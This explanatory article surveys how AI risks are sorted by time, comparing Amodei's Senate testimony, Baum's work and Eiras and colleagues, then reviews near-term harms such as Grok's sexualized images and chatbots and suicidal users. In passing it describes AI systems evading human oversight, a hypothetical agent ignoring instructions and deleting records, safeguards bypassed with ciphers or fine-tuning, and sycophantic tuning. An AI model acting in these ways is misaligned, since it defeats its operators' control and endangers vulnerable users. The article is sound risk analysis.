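# Sorting the risks of generative AI into near-term, mid-term and long-term

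## What it means to sort AI risks by time, and where the practice began

Sorting AI risks by time means grouping the harms that AI might cause by when people expect them, usually into near-term, mid-term and long-term. Companies, researchers and governments all do it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used three such groups in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing that July. His "short-term" group covered risks that current systems already pose or soon will. His "medium-term" group included a chatbot that supplies the steps an amateur is missing in making a biological weapon, and his "long-term" group included an AI system that its operators can no longer stop or correct. He did not list fake nude pictures of real women, made with image generators, in the short-term group, but they clearly belong there. Two months before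 Amodei's hearing, in one printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal had counted deepfakes and the harassment of women among the harms that people had already seen.

Risks can also be sorted by cause instead of time, as in the International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by a large group of experts. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the review groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The fake picture and the weapon would both count as malicious use, since in each case a person sets out to do harm.

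### The basic terms

Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, sound, video or code in response to an input. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) define generative AI in much the same way in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*.

A harm is damage to people or to something they depend on. A risk is a harm that may or may not happen. Risks differ in how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Both are separate from when it would happen, so a harm expected soon may be trivial and one decades away may be almost certain. Much of the trouble with sorting risks by time comes from treating the date as if it determined likelihood and severity.

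Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. Loss of control usually means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct them. Writers disagree about how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 reserves it for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold, the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It also adopts a distinction between passive loss of control, where people hand important decisions to AI out of trust or competitive pressure, and active loss of control, where AI systems get around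 human oversight. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest reading it covers even a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails.

The category depends on the definition. Loss of control is a near-term risk if the disobedient chatbot counts, but it stays in the long-term group, where Amodei put it, if only irrecoverable cases do.

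A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that a permanent loss of control over AI might leave people alive but marginal indefinitely. That outcome would also count as existential.

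### Presentists and futurists

Sorting AI problems by time is older than chatbots and began with a disagreement between two groups. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) calls them "futurists", who think attention should go to radically transformative AI that may come one day, and "presentists", who think it should go to AI that already exists or soon will.

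Baum traced the futurists back to the beginnings of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent" machine that would improve itself and far surpass human intelligence. Early forecasts of human-level machines failed, and the field entered a slump known as an AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow systems that did one job, and many came to see talk of thinking machines as a threat to their respectability. Baum traced the presentists to this shift. For a long time they were the mainstream, while the futurists were a minority with a few famous members.

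Then deep learning, a method that trains large neural networks on a lot of data, began to work very well. This gave people real products to worry about and made the distant forecasts seem less far-fetched. At about the same time, in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about machines that surpass humans, which won the futurists a serious hearing. The presentists objected. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that the existential worry was a distraction from discrimination by existing algorithms. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared concern about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Another researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that distant events can still matter.

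Baum's account of the dispute between presentists and futurists suggests that timing was the smaller part of it. Some futurists are engineers who want to build general intelligence. Others start from the ethical principle that every life counts equally, including future lives. Because there may be vastly more future people than people alive now, they conclude that even a small chance of an AI that ends or redirects civilization outweighs nearly anything happening this year. They can hold this view even if they think such an AI is far off. Baum saw an irony in the fact that the principle of equality behind objections to racial bias in sentencing software also leads futurists to pass over that bias. Presentists distrust claims that nobody can test. They also find a readier audience, since politicians and the public care most about immediate problems.

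Baum identified the two factions through reading, observation and conversation rather than a survey, and he conceded that some experts accept both claims. He also found a similar split in nanotechnology, where a mainstream majority wanted attention and money for existing work and a minority focused on transformative work in the distant future. The pattern may therefore reflect how people argue over new technologies more than anything specific to AI.

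Baum proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who build AI for its intellectual interest, and "societalists", who care about its effects on society, whether soon or far off. He sided with the societalists, who could then work together on professional norms, policy, and technical research that makes any AI safer. One example he gave of such research was a 2016 paper on avoiding unintended harms from AI systems. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, had told an interviewer that the problems in it mattered for both near and distant AI, so the distinction was unnecessary. Seven years after the paper, Amodei presented the Senate with a list of risks divided by time.

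In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also wanted to reconcile the two groups, but they kept the distinction between them and argued for more exchange. They described one group as concerned with immediate or imminent challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other with less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They argued that the second group should care about present problems because policies, research directions and collaborations that take shape now could affect how the later problems turn out. The first group could in turn use the second's forecasting and contingency planning. This argument is stronger than an appeal for civility because it gives each group a self-interested reason to listen. But much of the benefit would be lost if advanced AI turned out to have little in common with the systems of 2019.

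A later paper, *Bridging the gap*, borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on why. It also treated the divide between the communities as a claim rather than an established fact.

The two labels also never had one settled meaning. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed the literature and found writers who defined one label by date and the other by AI's level of ability. A 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise, or grow much worse, once AI is far more advanced. Neither definition covers a slow effect of today's systems, such as a hiring algorithm that entrenches inequality over forty years, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the research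 community might be neglecting such effects for this reason. They also thought the labels made people argue past each other. Their example was Etzioni, who answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon.

### A middle period

Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, saw a large cluster of work on current applications, a smaller one on existential risk, and "a wide gap" in the middle. They were legal scholars at UCLA starting a research project, and they said they wanted questions that suited their expertise and that fewer people were studying. They did not claim that the middle held the worst dangers.

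Parson and colleagues' account of the middle range is still useful because it does not depend on dates. They observed that AI products of the time fit into decisions that people and organizations already made, such as when a doctor gets advice from a program or a bank uses one to score a loan. The middle range begins when AI works at such a scale that the activity itself changes, for example when a system coordinates economic production more widely than any single firm does, or takes over part of the work of courts and legislatures. It ends when AI becomes self-directed; until then, people remain substantially in charge. Parson and colleagues admitted that these boundaries were diffuse, and the lower one is hard to find in practice because many AI systems were already running at enormous scale in 2019.

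Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, made that criticism, credited the UCLA group as rare predecessors, and suggested a different use for the middle period, which he thought could be common ground between presentists and futurists. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that some intermediate period matters to both groups because it is close enough for presentists and consequential enough for futurists. He recognized that it could just as easily be a "dead zone", too unclear for presentists and too dull for futurists. The outcome depends mostly on whether today's techniques and institutions last until human-level AI arrives.

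Baum tested the idea on four subjects. Support was strong for governance institutions, which tend to outlast their founders' intentions (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council are still those of 1945). Support was ambiguous for cooperation among AI developers. For corporate development, it depended on the open question of whether work toward human-level AI would be profitable along the way. For militaries, he saw substantial potential. He based these conclusions on his own reasoning about what each faction ought to find important, given its values, and acknowledged that he had not asked any presentists or futurists.

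### Why three categories suited lawmakers

In 2020 this was a matter for specialists. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months legislators needed some way to talk about AI risk in public. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that it could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. He then raised disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud, and called the loss of huge numbers of jobs perhaps the biggest nightmare.

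These complaints concerned the present or the near future, but the same senators were also hearing warnings of human extinction. Soon after the May hearing, the heads of the major AI companies, including Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Blumenthal opened the next hearing, in July, by saying that he kept hearing the word "scary" from the public and that the image of a machine out of control held people's attention. He then said that the dangers were "not just extinction, but loss of jobs".

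A two-part scheme is awkward for a politician in this position, because serious people will object whether the politician focuses on harms that constituents already complain about or on a catastrophe that seems fictional. A middle category makes the choice easier because it can include dangers grave enough to justify new law and close enough for a legislator to raise without embarrassment. Amodei had tried out the three-part scheme at a conference two weeks before the July hearing. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that when an interviewer there asked him about existential risk, he answered with all three categories and advised the audience not to "freak out" about the long-term one. In the Senate he spent most of his time on mid-term risks.

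There is some sign that this worked. Before any witness spoke in July, Blumenthal repeated the written testimony's warning that the most severe biological dangers might be two years away. Another witness, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ordered his list similarly, from immediate risks like discrimination, to growing ones like disinformation, to a future loss of control over superhuman AI. But the senators did not adopt the scheme wholesale. Hawley's stated priorities were workers, kids, consumers and national security, a list of who might get hurt, and Blumenthal insisted that the future was "here and now".

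Two schemes from these years set out all three categories with some care, one in Amodei's testimony and the other in the conference paper by Eiras and colleagues. Eiras and colleagues were arguing for the responsible release of open-source models, and they cite Anthropic's scheme as similar to theirs.

### What a scheme has to do

Any scheme for sorting AI risks by time has to draw boundaries between categories, assign each risk to one, help people decide what to work on first, and allow for revision when things change. The boundaries may be based on dates, on what AI systems can do, or on how widely they are used. Brundage's two definitions show how easily a writer can switch between these without noticing.

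Job loss shows how hard it can be to assign a risk to one period. Blumenthal treated it as a nightmare already looming. Parson and colleagues thought it both an immediate concern and a larger future one. In Baum's reading, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh listed wide-scale job loss among the long-term issues. Amodei gave up on placing it and said that it probably takes a different form in each period. That is sensible, but it means his scheme doesn't assign a period to one of the harms voters fear most.

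Sorting risks by time has practical consequences when people use it to set priorities, but dates alone are not enough to set them. A presentist and a futurist could agree on the date of every risk in a list and still rank the risks in opposite orders, because they disagree about how much certainty to demand and how much weight to give people not yet born.

Baum noted that near, mid and long term were relative to when he was writing, 2019 to 2020, and that what belongs in each could change over time. A list with dates in it therefore becomes outdated unless someone revises it. In July 2023, Amodei expected his "medium-term" risks in two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026.

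## How the boundaries between the categories are drawn

Years are only one way to separate near-term risks from later ones. Amodei defined his medium-term category by years and his long-term category by the growing independence of AI systems. Eiras and colleagues based their categories on how widely people use the technology and whether it has changed fundamentally, not on years. Baum, writing in 2020, considered both what engineers can already build and how capable the result is. The same risk can therefore fall into different categories. Using AI to make a biological weapon is a medium-term risk for Amodei and, on the most natural reading, a long-term one for Eiras and colleagues.

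### Boundaries set by date

In his written testimony, Amodei defined short-term risks as those present in current AI systems or that "imminently will be present". His examples were privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors, and misinformation or propaganda. He defined medium-term risks as those "we will face in two to three years". Long-term risks "relate to where AI is ultimately going", and he gave no years for them.

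The two-to-three-year figure was a forecast about capability. Amodei measured the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips that train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together these rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or from about 30 times in two years to 8,000 times in three. The range is very wide, and no formula converts this growth into what a model can do for someone in a laboratory.

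The date also depended on a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. They tested whether AI systems could supply knowledge that a biological attack requires and that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this that there was a substantial risk that systems two to three years later would fill in all of them without suitable safeguards. He described the study only in broad terms and offered senators a private briefing, so a reader of the testimony could not judge how bold the extrapolation was.

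The study is also hard to place in his categories. Amodei said that current systems were showing the first signs of biological risk, and he defined short-term risks as those present in current systems. He presumably meant that the risk would become severe in two to three years, but severity isn't part of his definition, and he counted misinformation as short-term without considering how much damage it was already doing.

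When he summarized the three categories aloud, he left out the years. In the hearing record printed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, medium-term risks come from misuse as systems "become better at science and engineering tasks", and long-term risks arise as models become "truly autonomous". These boundaries are based on capability, so they match the written ones, which are set in years, only if the forecast is right. If models had taken ten years to become good at biology, the risk would still have been medium-term by the spoken definition, but it would have come seven years too late for the written one. Blumenthal seems to have understood the date as a forecast, since he told the hearing that the wait might be shorter than two years because development was speeding up.

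Amodei's long-term category depends on autonomy in both versions. He wrote that most AI systems in 2023 only conversed with their users, but that systems that act directly on the world could become harder to control. He described a spectrum of problems, with a threat to humanity as a whole at the far end. He also included the misuse of highly autonomous systems and their catastrophic mistakes. Misuse therefore appears in both the medium and the long term, but involves different kinds of AI systems.

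### Boundaries set by adoption and technical advance

Eiras and colleagues based their stages on "adoption rates and technological advancements instead of time elapsed". In the near term, people explore and experiment with existing technology, mainly transformers (the design behind chatbots) and diffusion models (a common design for image generators), while investment and use rise. In the mid term, people adopt that same technology widely and developers scale it up. Capabilities improve predictably but not radically. Eiras and colleagues expected this stage to bring more models that handle several kinds of data, more systems that take actions as well as answer questions (agentic systems), and more that look up documents before they answer.

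The long term begins with a technological advance that creates "dramatically greater AI capabilities". The examples given were a new AI paradigm, a departure from traditional deep learning, and more efficient use of data. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, a longer version of the conference paper, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) kept these definitions but narrowed the long-term one by assuming, for the purposes of discussion, that the advance amounts to artificial general intelligence. They defined this as a system with high performance on a wide range of cognitive or information tasks, and accepted that it might never arrive.

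Both versions describe the framework as "similar to Anthropic, 2023", which their bibliographies list as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, not Amodei's testimony. The policy ties the company's safeguards to how capable its models have become, so the comparison makes sense for a framework that avoids using elapsed time. The testimony would have been a strange source to cite, since it uses a period of two to three years.

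The boundary between near and mid term matters little in either version. Eiras and colleagues assess the two stages together as "near to mid-term", and the longer version treats this combined phase as already under way. That is reasonable in a paper about whether developers should release open models now, but it reduces the three-part scheme to two parts, before and after the advance.

Adoption would be hard to use as a boundary because Eiras and colleagues gave no share of people or firms that would count as widespread, and a software company may depend on AI years before a rural hospital does. The measure also suits some harms better than others. A biased screening tool does more damage as more employers use it, so adoption is a sensible measure for bias. But one competent user may be enough to make a biological weapon, so the number of other people using the same chatbot hardly matters.

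### Boundaries set by feasibility, capability and control

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum listed six dimensions that can separate the near, medium and long term. The simplest is the date. Feasibility runs from AI that is already possible to AI that would be hardest to achieve. Certainty is closely related, and runs from what engineers can clearly build to what is most speculative. Capability runs from the least to the most able AI, and impact from the mildest effects on society to the most extreme. Urgency runs the other way, since the near term is arguably the most urgent. (Prunkl and Whittlestone used four dimensions.)

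Impact is the most complicated of the six because it depends on whose lives count. Baum compared the effects of each period's AI on the society of that period, and supposed that these effects would grow as AI became more capable and more widely used. Someone who cares only about people alive today, or who discounts future effects, could rank the near term highest instead. Baum also considered counting all the effects of a period's AI on later periods, which would raise the ranking of present systems because some of their effects may last.

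The same AI is often near-term on one dimension and long-term on another. Baum's example was the B-52H, an American bomber built in the 1960s that the military plans to keep flying through the 2050s. If the air force installed today's targeting software and never replaced it, the software would be near-term by feasibility but still in use decades later. He thought this quite possible, since a 2016 report had found US nuclear weapon systems running on 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. Conversely, some estimates in surveys of AI researchers put human-level AI only a short time away. If they were right, the most capable AI on Baum's list would be among the first to arrive.

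Baum defined near-term AI by its feasibility and long-term AI by its capability. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are actively working on it and have a "clear path" to building and deploying it without a major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI falls between the two. Baum considered defining long-term AI by its large and transformative effects, but noted that the AI of 2020 arguably already met that definition. He also acknowledged that words such as "clear" and "major" are vague.

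Baum took his two measures from the two camps he was trying to reconcile. Presentists tend to talk about what is feasible and certain, and futurists about capability and impact, so his definitions stayed close to the way people already spoke. However, his definitions of near-term and long-term can overlap. If a company had a clear path to human-level AI, that AI would be both near-term and long-term, and there would be no medium term.

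Parson and colleagues defined their middle range by AI's role in society, using scale of use to set the lower boundary and human control to set the upper one. Baum thought this definition was reasonable for people who study governance, but he objected that long-term AI would not necessarily escape control. Many discussions of long-term AI are about how to keep it under control.

Because they define the middle range by human control, a serious loss of control would count as long-term even if it happened next week. This definition is more useful to a historian dividing up the past than to a regulator who wants to know whether a loss of control might happen soon.

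### Five risks under three rules

The table applies the definitions of Amodei, Eiras and colleagues, and Baum to five risks. One of them is voice-clone fraud, in which a criminal uses an AI copy of someone's voice to trick that person's relative or colleague into sending money. A placement is marked "Stated" if the authors made it themselves and "Inferred" if it follows from their definitions or from the closest example they gave.

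Baum's column needs more interpretation than the others. He sorted AI systems rather than harms, so each placement depends on what kind of AI the harm requires. He also defined his terms from the standpoint of 2019 to 2020. For a fair comparison, the table applies his rule as of July 2023, when Amodei testified.

| Risk | Amodei | Eiras and colleagues | Baum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased output | Short-term (stated) | Near to mid-term (stated) | Near-term (inferred: existing systems produce it) |
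| Voice-clone fraud | Short-term (inferred: he listed misinformation, not fraud) | Near to mid-term (inferred: they listed personalized scams, not cloned voices) | Near-term (inferred: the tools already existed) |
| Biological misuse | Medium-term (stated) | Long-term (inferred: they placed chemical warfare and bioterrorism there) | Near-term or medium-term (inferred: depends on whether a clear path existed) |
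| Job loss | A different form in each period (stated) | Near to mid-term for some knowledge workers, long-term for mass unemployment (both stated) | Near-term where existing tools suffice, long-term where it takes human-level AI (both inferred) |
| Loss of control | Long-term (stated) | Long-term (stated) | Long-term if it takes human-level AI (inferred) |

Biased output and voice-clone fraud are easy to categorise, but biological misuse is harder, and the long-term label for Eiras and colleagues needs some defence. In the conference paper they wrote that AI might in the long term develop capabilities with catastrophic consequences, "such as chemical warfare and environmental disaster", and that existing models were too limited for this to be a substantial concern. They did not mention biology there. In the longer version they listed bioterrorism among the causes that earlier writers had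 proposed for an existential catastrophe from AGI. But they also discussed bioweapons in that paper's near to mid-term part, in a table of "perceived" threats, where they argued that AI adds little to the danger.

Eiras and colleagues' reason was that a weapon requires materials. They thought the real obstacles were buying, shipping and handling controlled substances, and having the necessary laboratory equipment and skill. They believed that most of the useful information was already available in textbooks and research papers. Amodei believed nearly the opposite about information, since Anthropic's study concerned the steps that textbooks leave out. The two placements therefore rest on a factual disagreement about what stops a would-be attacker, which no definition of "mid-term" can settle.

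The definitions make the disagreement harder to see, though. Amodei based his forecast on a "straightforward extrapolation" of existing progress, and Eiras and colleagues describe the mid-term in much the same way, as existing technology scaled up at its current pace. If Amodei's extrapolation was right, biological misuse would seem to be a mid-term risk under their rule as well. It might even be near-term under Baum's rule, since it would require no breakthrough.

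Eiras and colleagues could reply that a model able to guide an amateur through making a weapon would have dramatically greater capabilities, and so would belong to the long term. But their definition is ambiguous, because it ties the long term to both a technological advance and the much greater capability it produces. They did not say where to place a model that became radically better through ordinary scaling alone. Such a model fits neither category, since their mid-term excludes radical improvement and their long-term requires a technological advance.

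Job loss is difficult to sort for the simpler reason that it covers several different events. In both papers, Eiras and colleagues warned that call-centre and software workers in low-income countries faced a serious risk of losing their jobs, which they treated as a near to mid-term problem. In the longer paper, they listed mass unemployment separately, as a risk of AGI. Baum also suspected that the most widespread job losses might require AGI. He quoted the writer Martin Ford, who found it hard to imagine what work would remain if machines could match people at thinking and at conceiving new ideas. Amodei declined to put job loss in one category, presumably because the term is too broad to sort, unlike a specific claim such as "chatbots will replace call-centre staff".

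Even the agreement on loss of control is weaker than it appears in the table. Amodei treated growing autonomy as the mark of the long term, whereas Eiras and colleagues expected agentic systems in the mid-term. An AI agent that ignored its company's instructions and deleted the customer records would fall at the mild end of Amodei's long-term spectrum. For Eiras and colleagues, the agent would be mid-term technology, but its disobedience would not fit any of the mid-term safety risks they listed, which were harmful content, bad advice and obedience to malicious users. They discussed uncontrollable AI only in connection with AGI.

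### Gaps in the boundaries

A boundary based on dates can be fixed or can move with the present. If it was fixed when Amodei testified, his medium term ended in July 2026. If it moves, the medium term is always two to three years away, so in October 2026 it means late 2028 to late 2029. The moving version is useful for planning, since Amodei wanted Congress to make policy for the technology of two to three years later, and that advice can be repeated every year. Checking whether he was right is easier with the fixed version. If people switch between the two, a forecast that keeps failing can stay "medium-term" indefinitely without anyone having to admit a mistake.

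Amodei's categories also leave some periods uncovered. A risk expected in a year is hardly imminent, but it is less than two years away. Someone in 2023 might also have expected chatbots to become good enough at chemistry to help a poisoner by 2030. That date is too late for the medium term, and the risk isn't long-term in his sense because it involves no autonomy.

Amodei's long-term category has no defined starting point. Systems that "gain more and more autonomy" do so gradually, and he did not say how much autonomy would place a system in this category. Elsewhere in the testimony, he proposed that safety tests could measure the capacity of autonomous systems to escape control, and he mentioned that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was trying to develop such tests. He could have said that the long term begins when a model demonstrates that capacity in a test. He thought the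 long-term risks were too abstract to make policy about directly, and suggested that work on more imminent risks would serve as practice. He didn't need a starting point for that purpose, but without one, legislators have no specific event by which to judge that the practice is over.

The scheme of Eiras and colleagues sets no dates that could become outdated, but its mid-term stage could last indefinitely. In the longer version they acknowledged that if AGI never comes, "we stay permanently in the mid-term stage". The mid-term could also continue after AGI arrives, because they gave no test for recognizing it. Their definition of AGI doesn't list the tasks or specify what score would count as high performance. They cited a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues that grades AI systems by performance and generality, and said that such levels help to make the idea usable, but they didn't choose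 a level as their boundary. They also noted that some people already saw "sparks" of AGI in the systems of the time. Two readers could accept every definition in the paper and still disagree about whether a new model marks the start of the long-term stage.

At the end of the conference paper, Eiras and colleagues wrote that their risk assessment rests on fundamental assumptions and needs re-evaluation if "disruptive unpredictable changes" violate them. That would cover a sudden breakthrough, but it would not obviously cover several years of steady, predictable improvement that add up to something just as dangerous, which is the path Amodei had described to the Senate.

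For open models, a late decision about the boundary could be harmful. Eiras and colleagues argued for releasing near to mid-term models partly because the catastrophic capabilities lay beyond that stage. The longer version of their paper also favoured openness in the long term, for other reasons such as keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. They acknowledged that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If developers recognized the advance that marks the boundary a year late, people would already have copies of the models released during that year.

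## Harms placed in the near term

The near term is the easiest of the three categories to check, because its harms should already be happening. Amodei listed privacy, copyright, bias, factual accuracy, and misinformation or propaganda. Eiras and colleagues described two ways harm could arise in the near to mid term. In the first, people use generative AI maliciously, for personalized scams, targeted harassment, sexually explicit content or large-scale disinformation. In the second, AI gives inaccurate or harmful advice to vulnerable people, who may then hurt themselves, drift towards extremist groups, or believe false claims about elections, health or the environment.

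Amodei's list is mostly about faults in a model, which a developer can look for before release. He told the Senate that Anthropic was already training its models to reduce bias and respect privacy. The two routes are about what happens to people once a model is in use, which a laboratory test is less likely to catch. Fake nudes and bad advice to suicidal users fit the routes easily but have no obvious place in Amodei's list, although he twice mentioned child safety elsewhere in the testimony.

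The lists overlap more than this suggests. Elsewhere in their paper, Eiras and colleagues also discussed copyright, bias, lost jobs and the energy used in training.

### Where the harms come from

Several of these harms begin with the training data. Developers first train a language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They scrape most of this text from the internet and, as Eiras and colleagues note, usually don't curate it. Much of it is under copyright, and models sometimes reproduce passages exactly, which researchers call memorization. The comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta over the use of copyrighted work, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The scraped text also includes what people have posted about themselves and each other, which creates privacy problems. Bias arises partly because online writing is disproportionately Western and in English. Factual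 errors have a different cause. Models learn which words tend to follow others, so they can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones.

Developers then train the model further on a smaller set of good examples and on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model more useful and less likely to produce offensive or dangerous content, but the safeguards are fragile. Eiras and colleagues cite studies in which researchers got around them by writing a request in a cipher or another language, or by giving the model a little extra training.

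Misuse doesn't require a faulty model, since scammers want a chatbot that writes well, just as other users do. Bad advice is more complicated, and the later training, in which developers tune the model to people's preferences, may contribute to it. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this tuning may make the model too agreeable, which is dangerous when a user is planning suicide.

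### Sexualized images of real people

Fake nudes now take almost no skill to make. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) describes research by Kaylee Williams of Columbia Journalism School on apps that turn an ordinary photo into a nude. Often one picture of the victim's face is enough, and 26 of the 29 apps offered a free trial or tier. All 29 could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. The others added female sex characteristics to a man's photo. The developers seem to have trained the underlying models mainly on pictures of women, so bias in the data helps determine whom the misuse hurts.

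Around the end of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made such an app unnecessary for many people by adding an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), users could alter online images of real people with requests as short as "remove her clothes".

The New York Times was one of two organizations that estimated how many sexualized images Grok produced. For *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, its reporters ran 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January 2026 through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. People then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated the total at 1.8 million sexualized images of women, or at least 41% of Grok's posts, and called this estimate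 conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over about 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and estimated a total of about three million. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could move that estimate by about a fifth in either direction.

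Neither organization counted victims. Particle.news notes in *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* that the CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show people who agreed to them, or the same person many times.

Surveys are better for counting victims. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF and its partners based the estimate on household interviews with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, combined with population figures. In some countries, the rate was one child in 25.

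Adults also report sexual deepfake abuse. Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Australia and her colleagues surveyed more than 7,200 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common, Study Says* (2026) reports that 7% said someone had made or shared an intimate AI image of them, or threatened to, since they turned 18.

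Men reported abuse more than twice as often as women, at 10.2% against 3.8%, according to UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images*. This is surprising because the apps that make such images cater mainly to men who want pictures of women. It may be because a survey can only count people who know about the images, and blackmailers have to tell their victims, whereas voyeurs don't. The rates are also a poor guide to how severe the harm is. HealthDay reports that among those affected, 42% of women feared for their safety, against 18% of men, and that 11% of men but only 1% of women said they were "OK with it".

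In a table of threats, Eiras and colleagues rated the skill and resources needed for a deepfake attack as low against an individual but very high "at scale", and they rated existing safeguards at scale as excellent. These ratings may be right for the case they had in mind, one attacker trying to sway an election. But the Grok images fit the ratings poorly, because they reached a huge scale without any large attacker. Many people each targeted one person at a time, which was easy, and a platform supplied the tool and the audience.

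They also argued that the developer of a closed model can respond quickly to a safety problem by restricting access, whereas nobody can withdraw an open one. X had that power over Grok's picture feature, but the power helps only if the company is willing to use it. X limited the feature to paying users on January 8 and 9 and restricted it further on January 14, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

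### Chatbots and people at risk of suicide

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports figures OpenAI released in October 2025 on ChatGPT users in a mental health crisis. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. In a given week, about 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

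These are counts of people in distress, and they are weak evidence of how many people ChatGPT has harmed. People may tell a chatbot about a suicide plan for the same reasons that others write about one in a diary, and some may be better off for telling it. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

Individual cases offer more direct evidence of harm. The Australian Psychological Society also reports one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A transcript can show what the chatbot told him, but it is much harder to establish that a person already at risk would have lived if the replies had been different.

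Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that, before releasing the figures, OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its own standard by 65 to 80%. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, gives GPT-5's accuracy in crisis responses as 91%. The other 9% would amount to about 100,000 of the 1.2 million users who express such thoughts each week only if OpenAI's test conversations resembled ordinary ones. OpenAI also wrote the standard and graded the responses itself.

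The figures show that this risk depends on adoption. At the same rate of 0.15%, a chatbot with 100 million users would have had 150,000 such people a week instead of 1.2 million. The number can grow without the model becoming more capable. Better responses reduce the risk, and if OpenAI's claim is right, its improvement would offset roughly a three- to fivefold increase in users.

### Persuasion

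Both lists include false or slanted content. But a chatbot can also change people's minds in conversation, and recent experiments suggest it does so better than skilled humans.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much each group of humans shifted opinion relative to the control group, and how many points more the AI systems shifted it.

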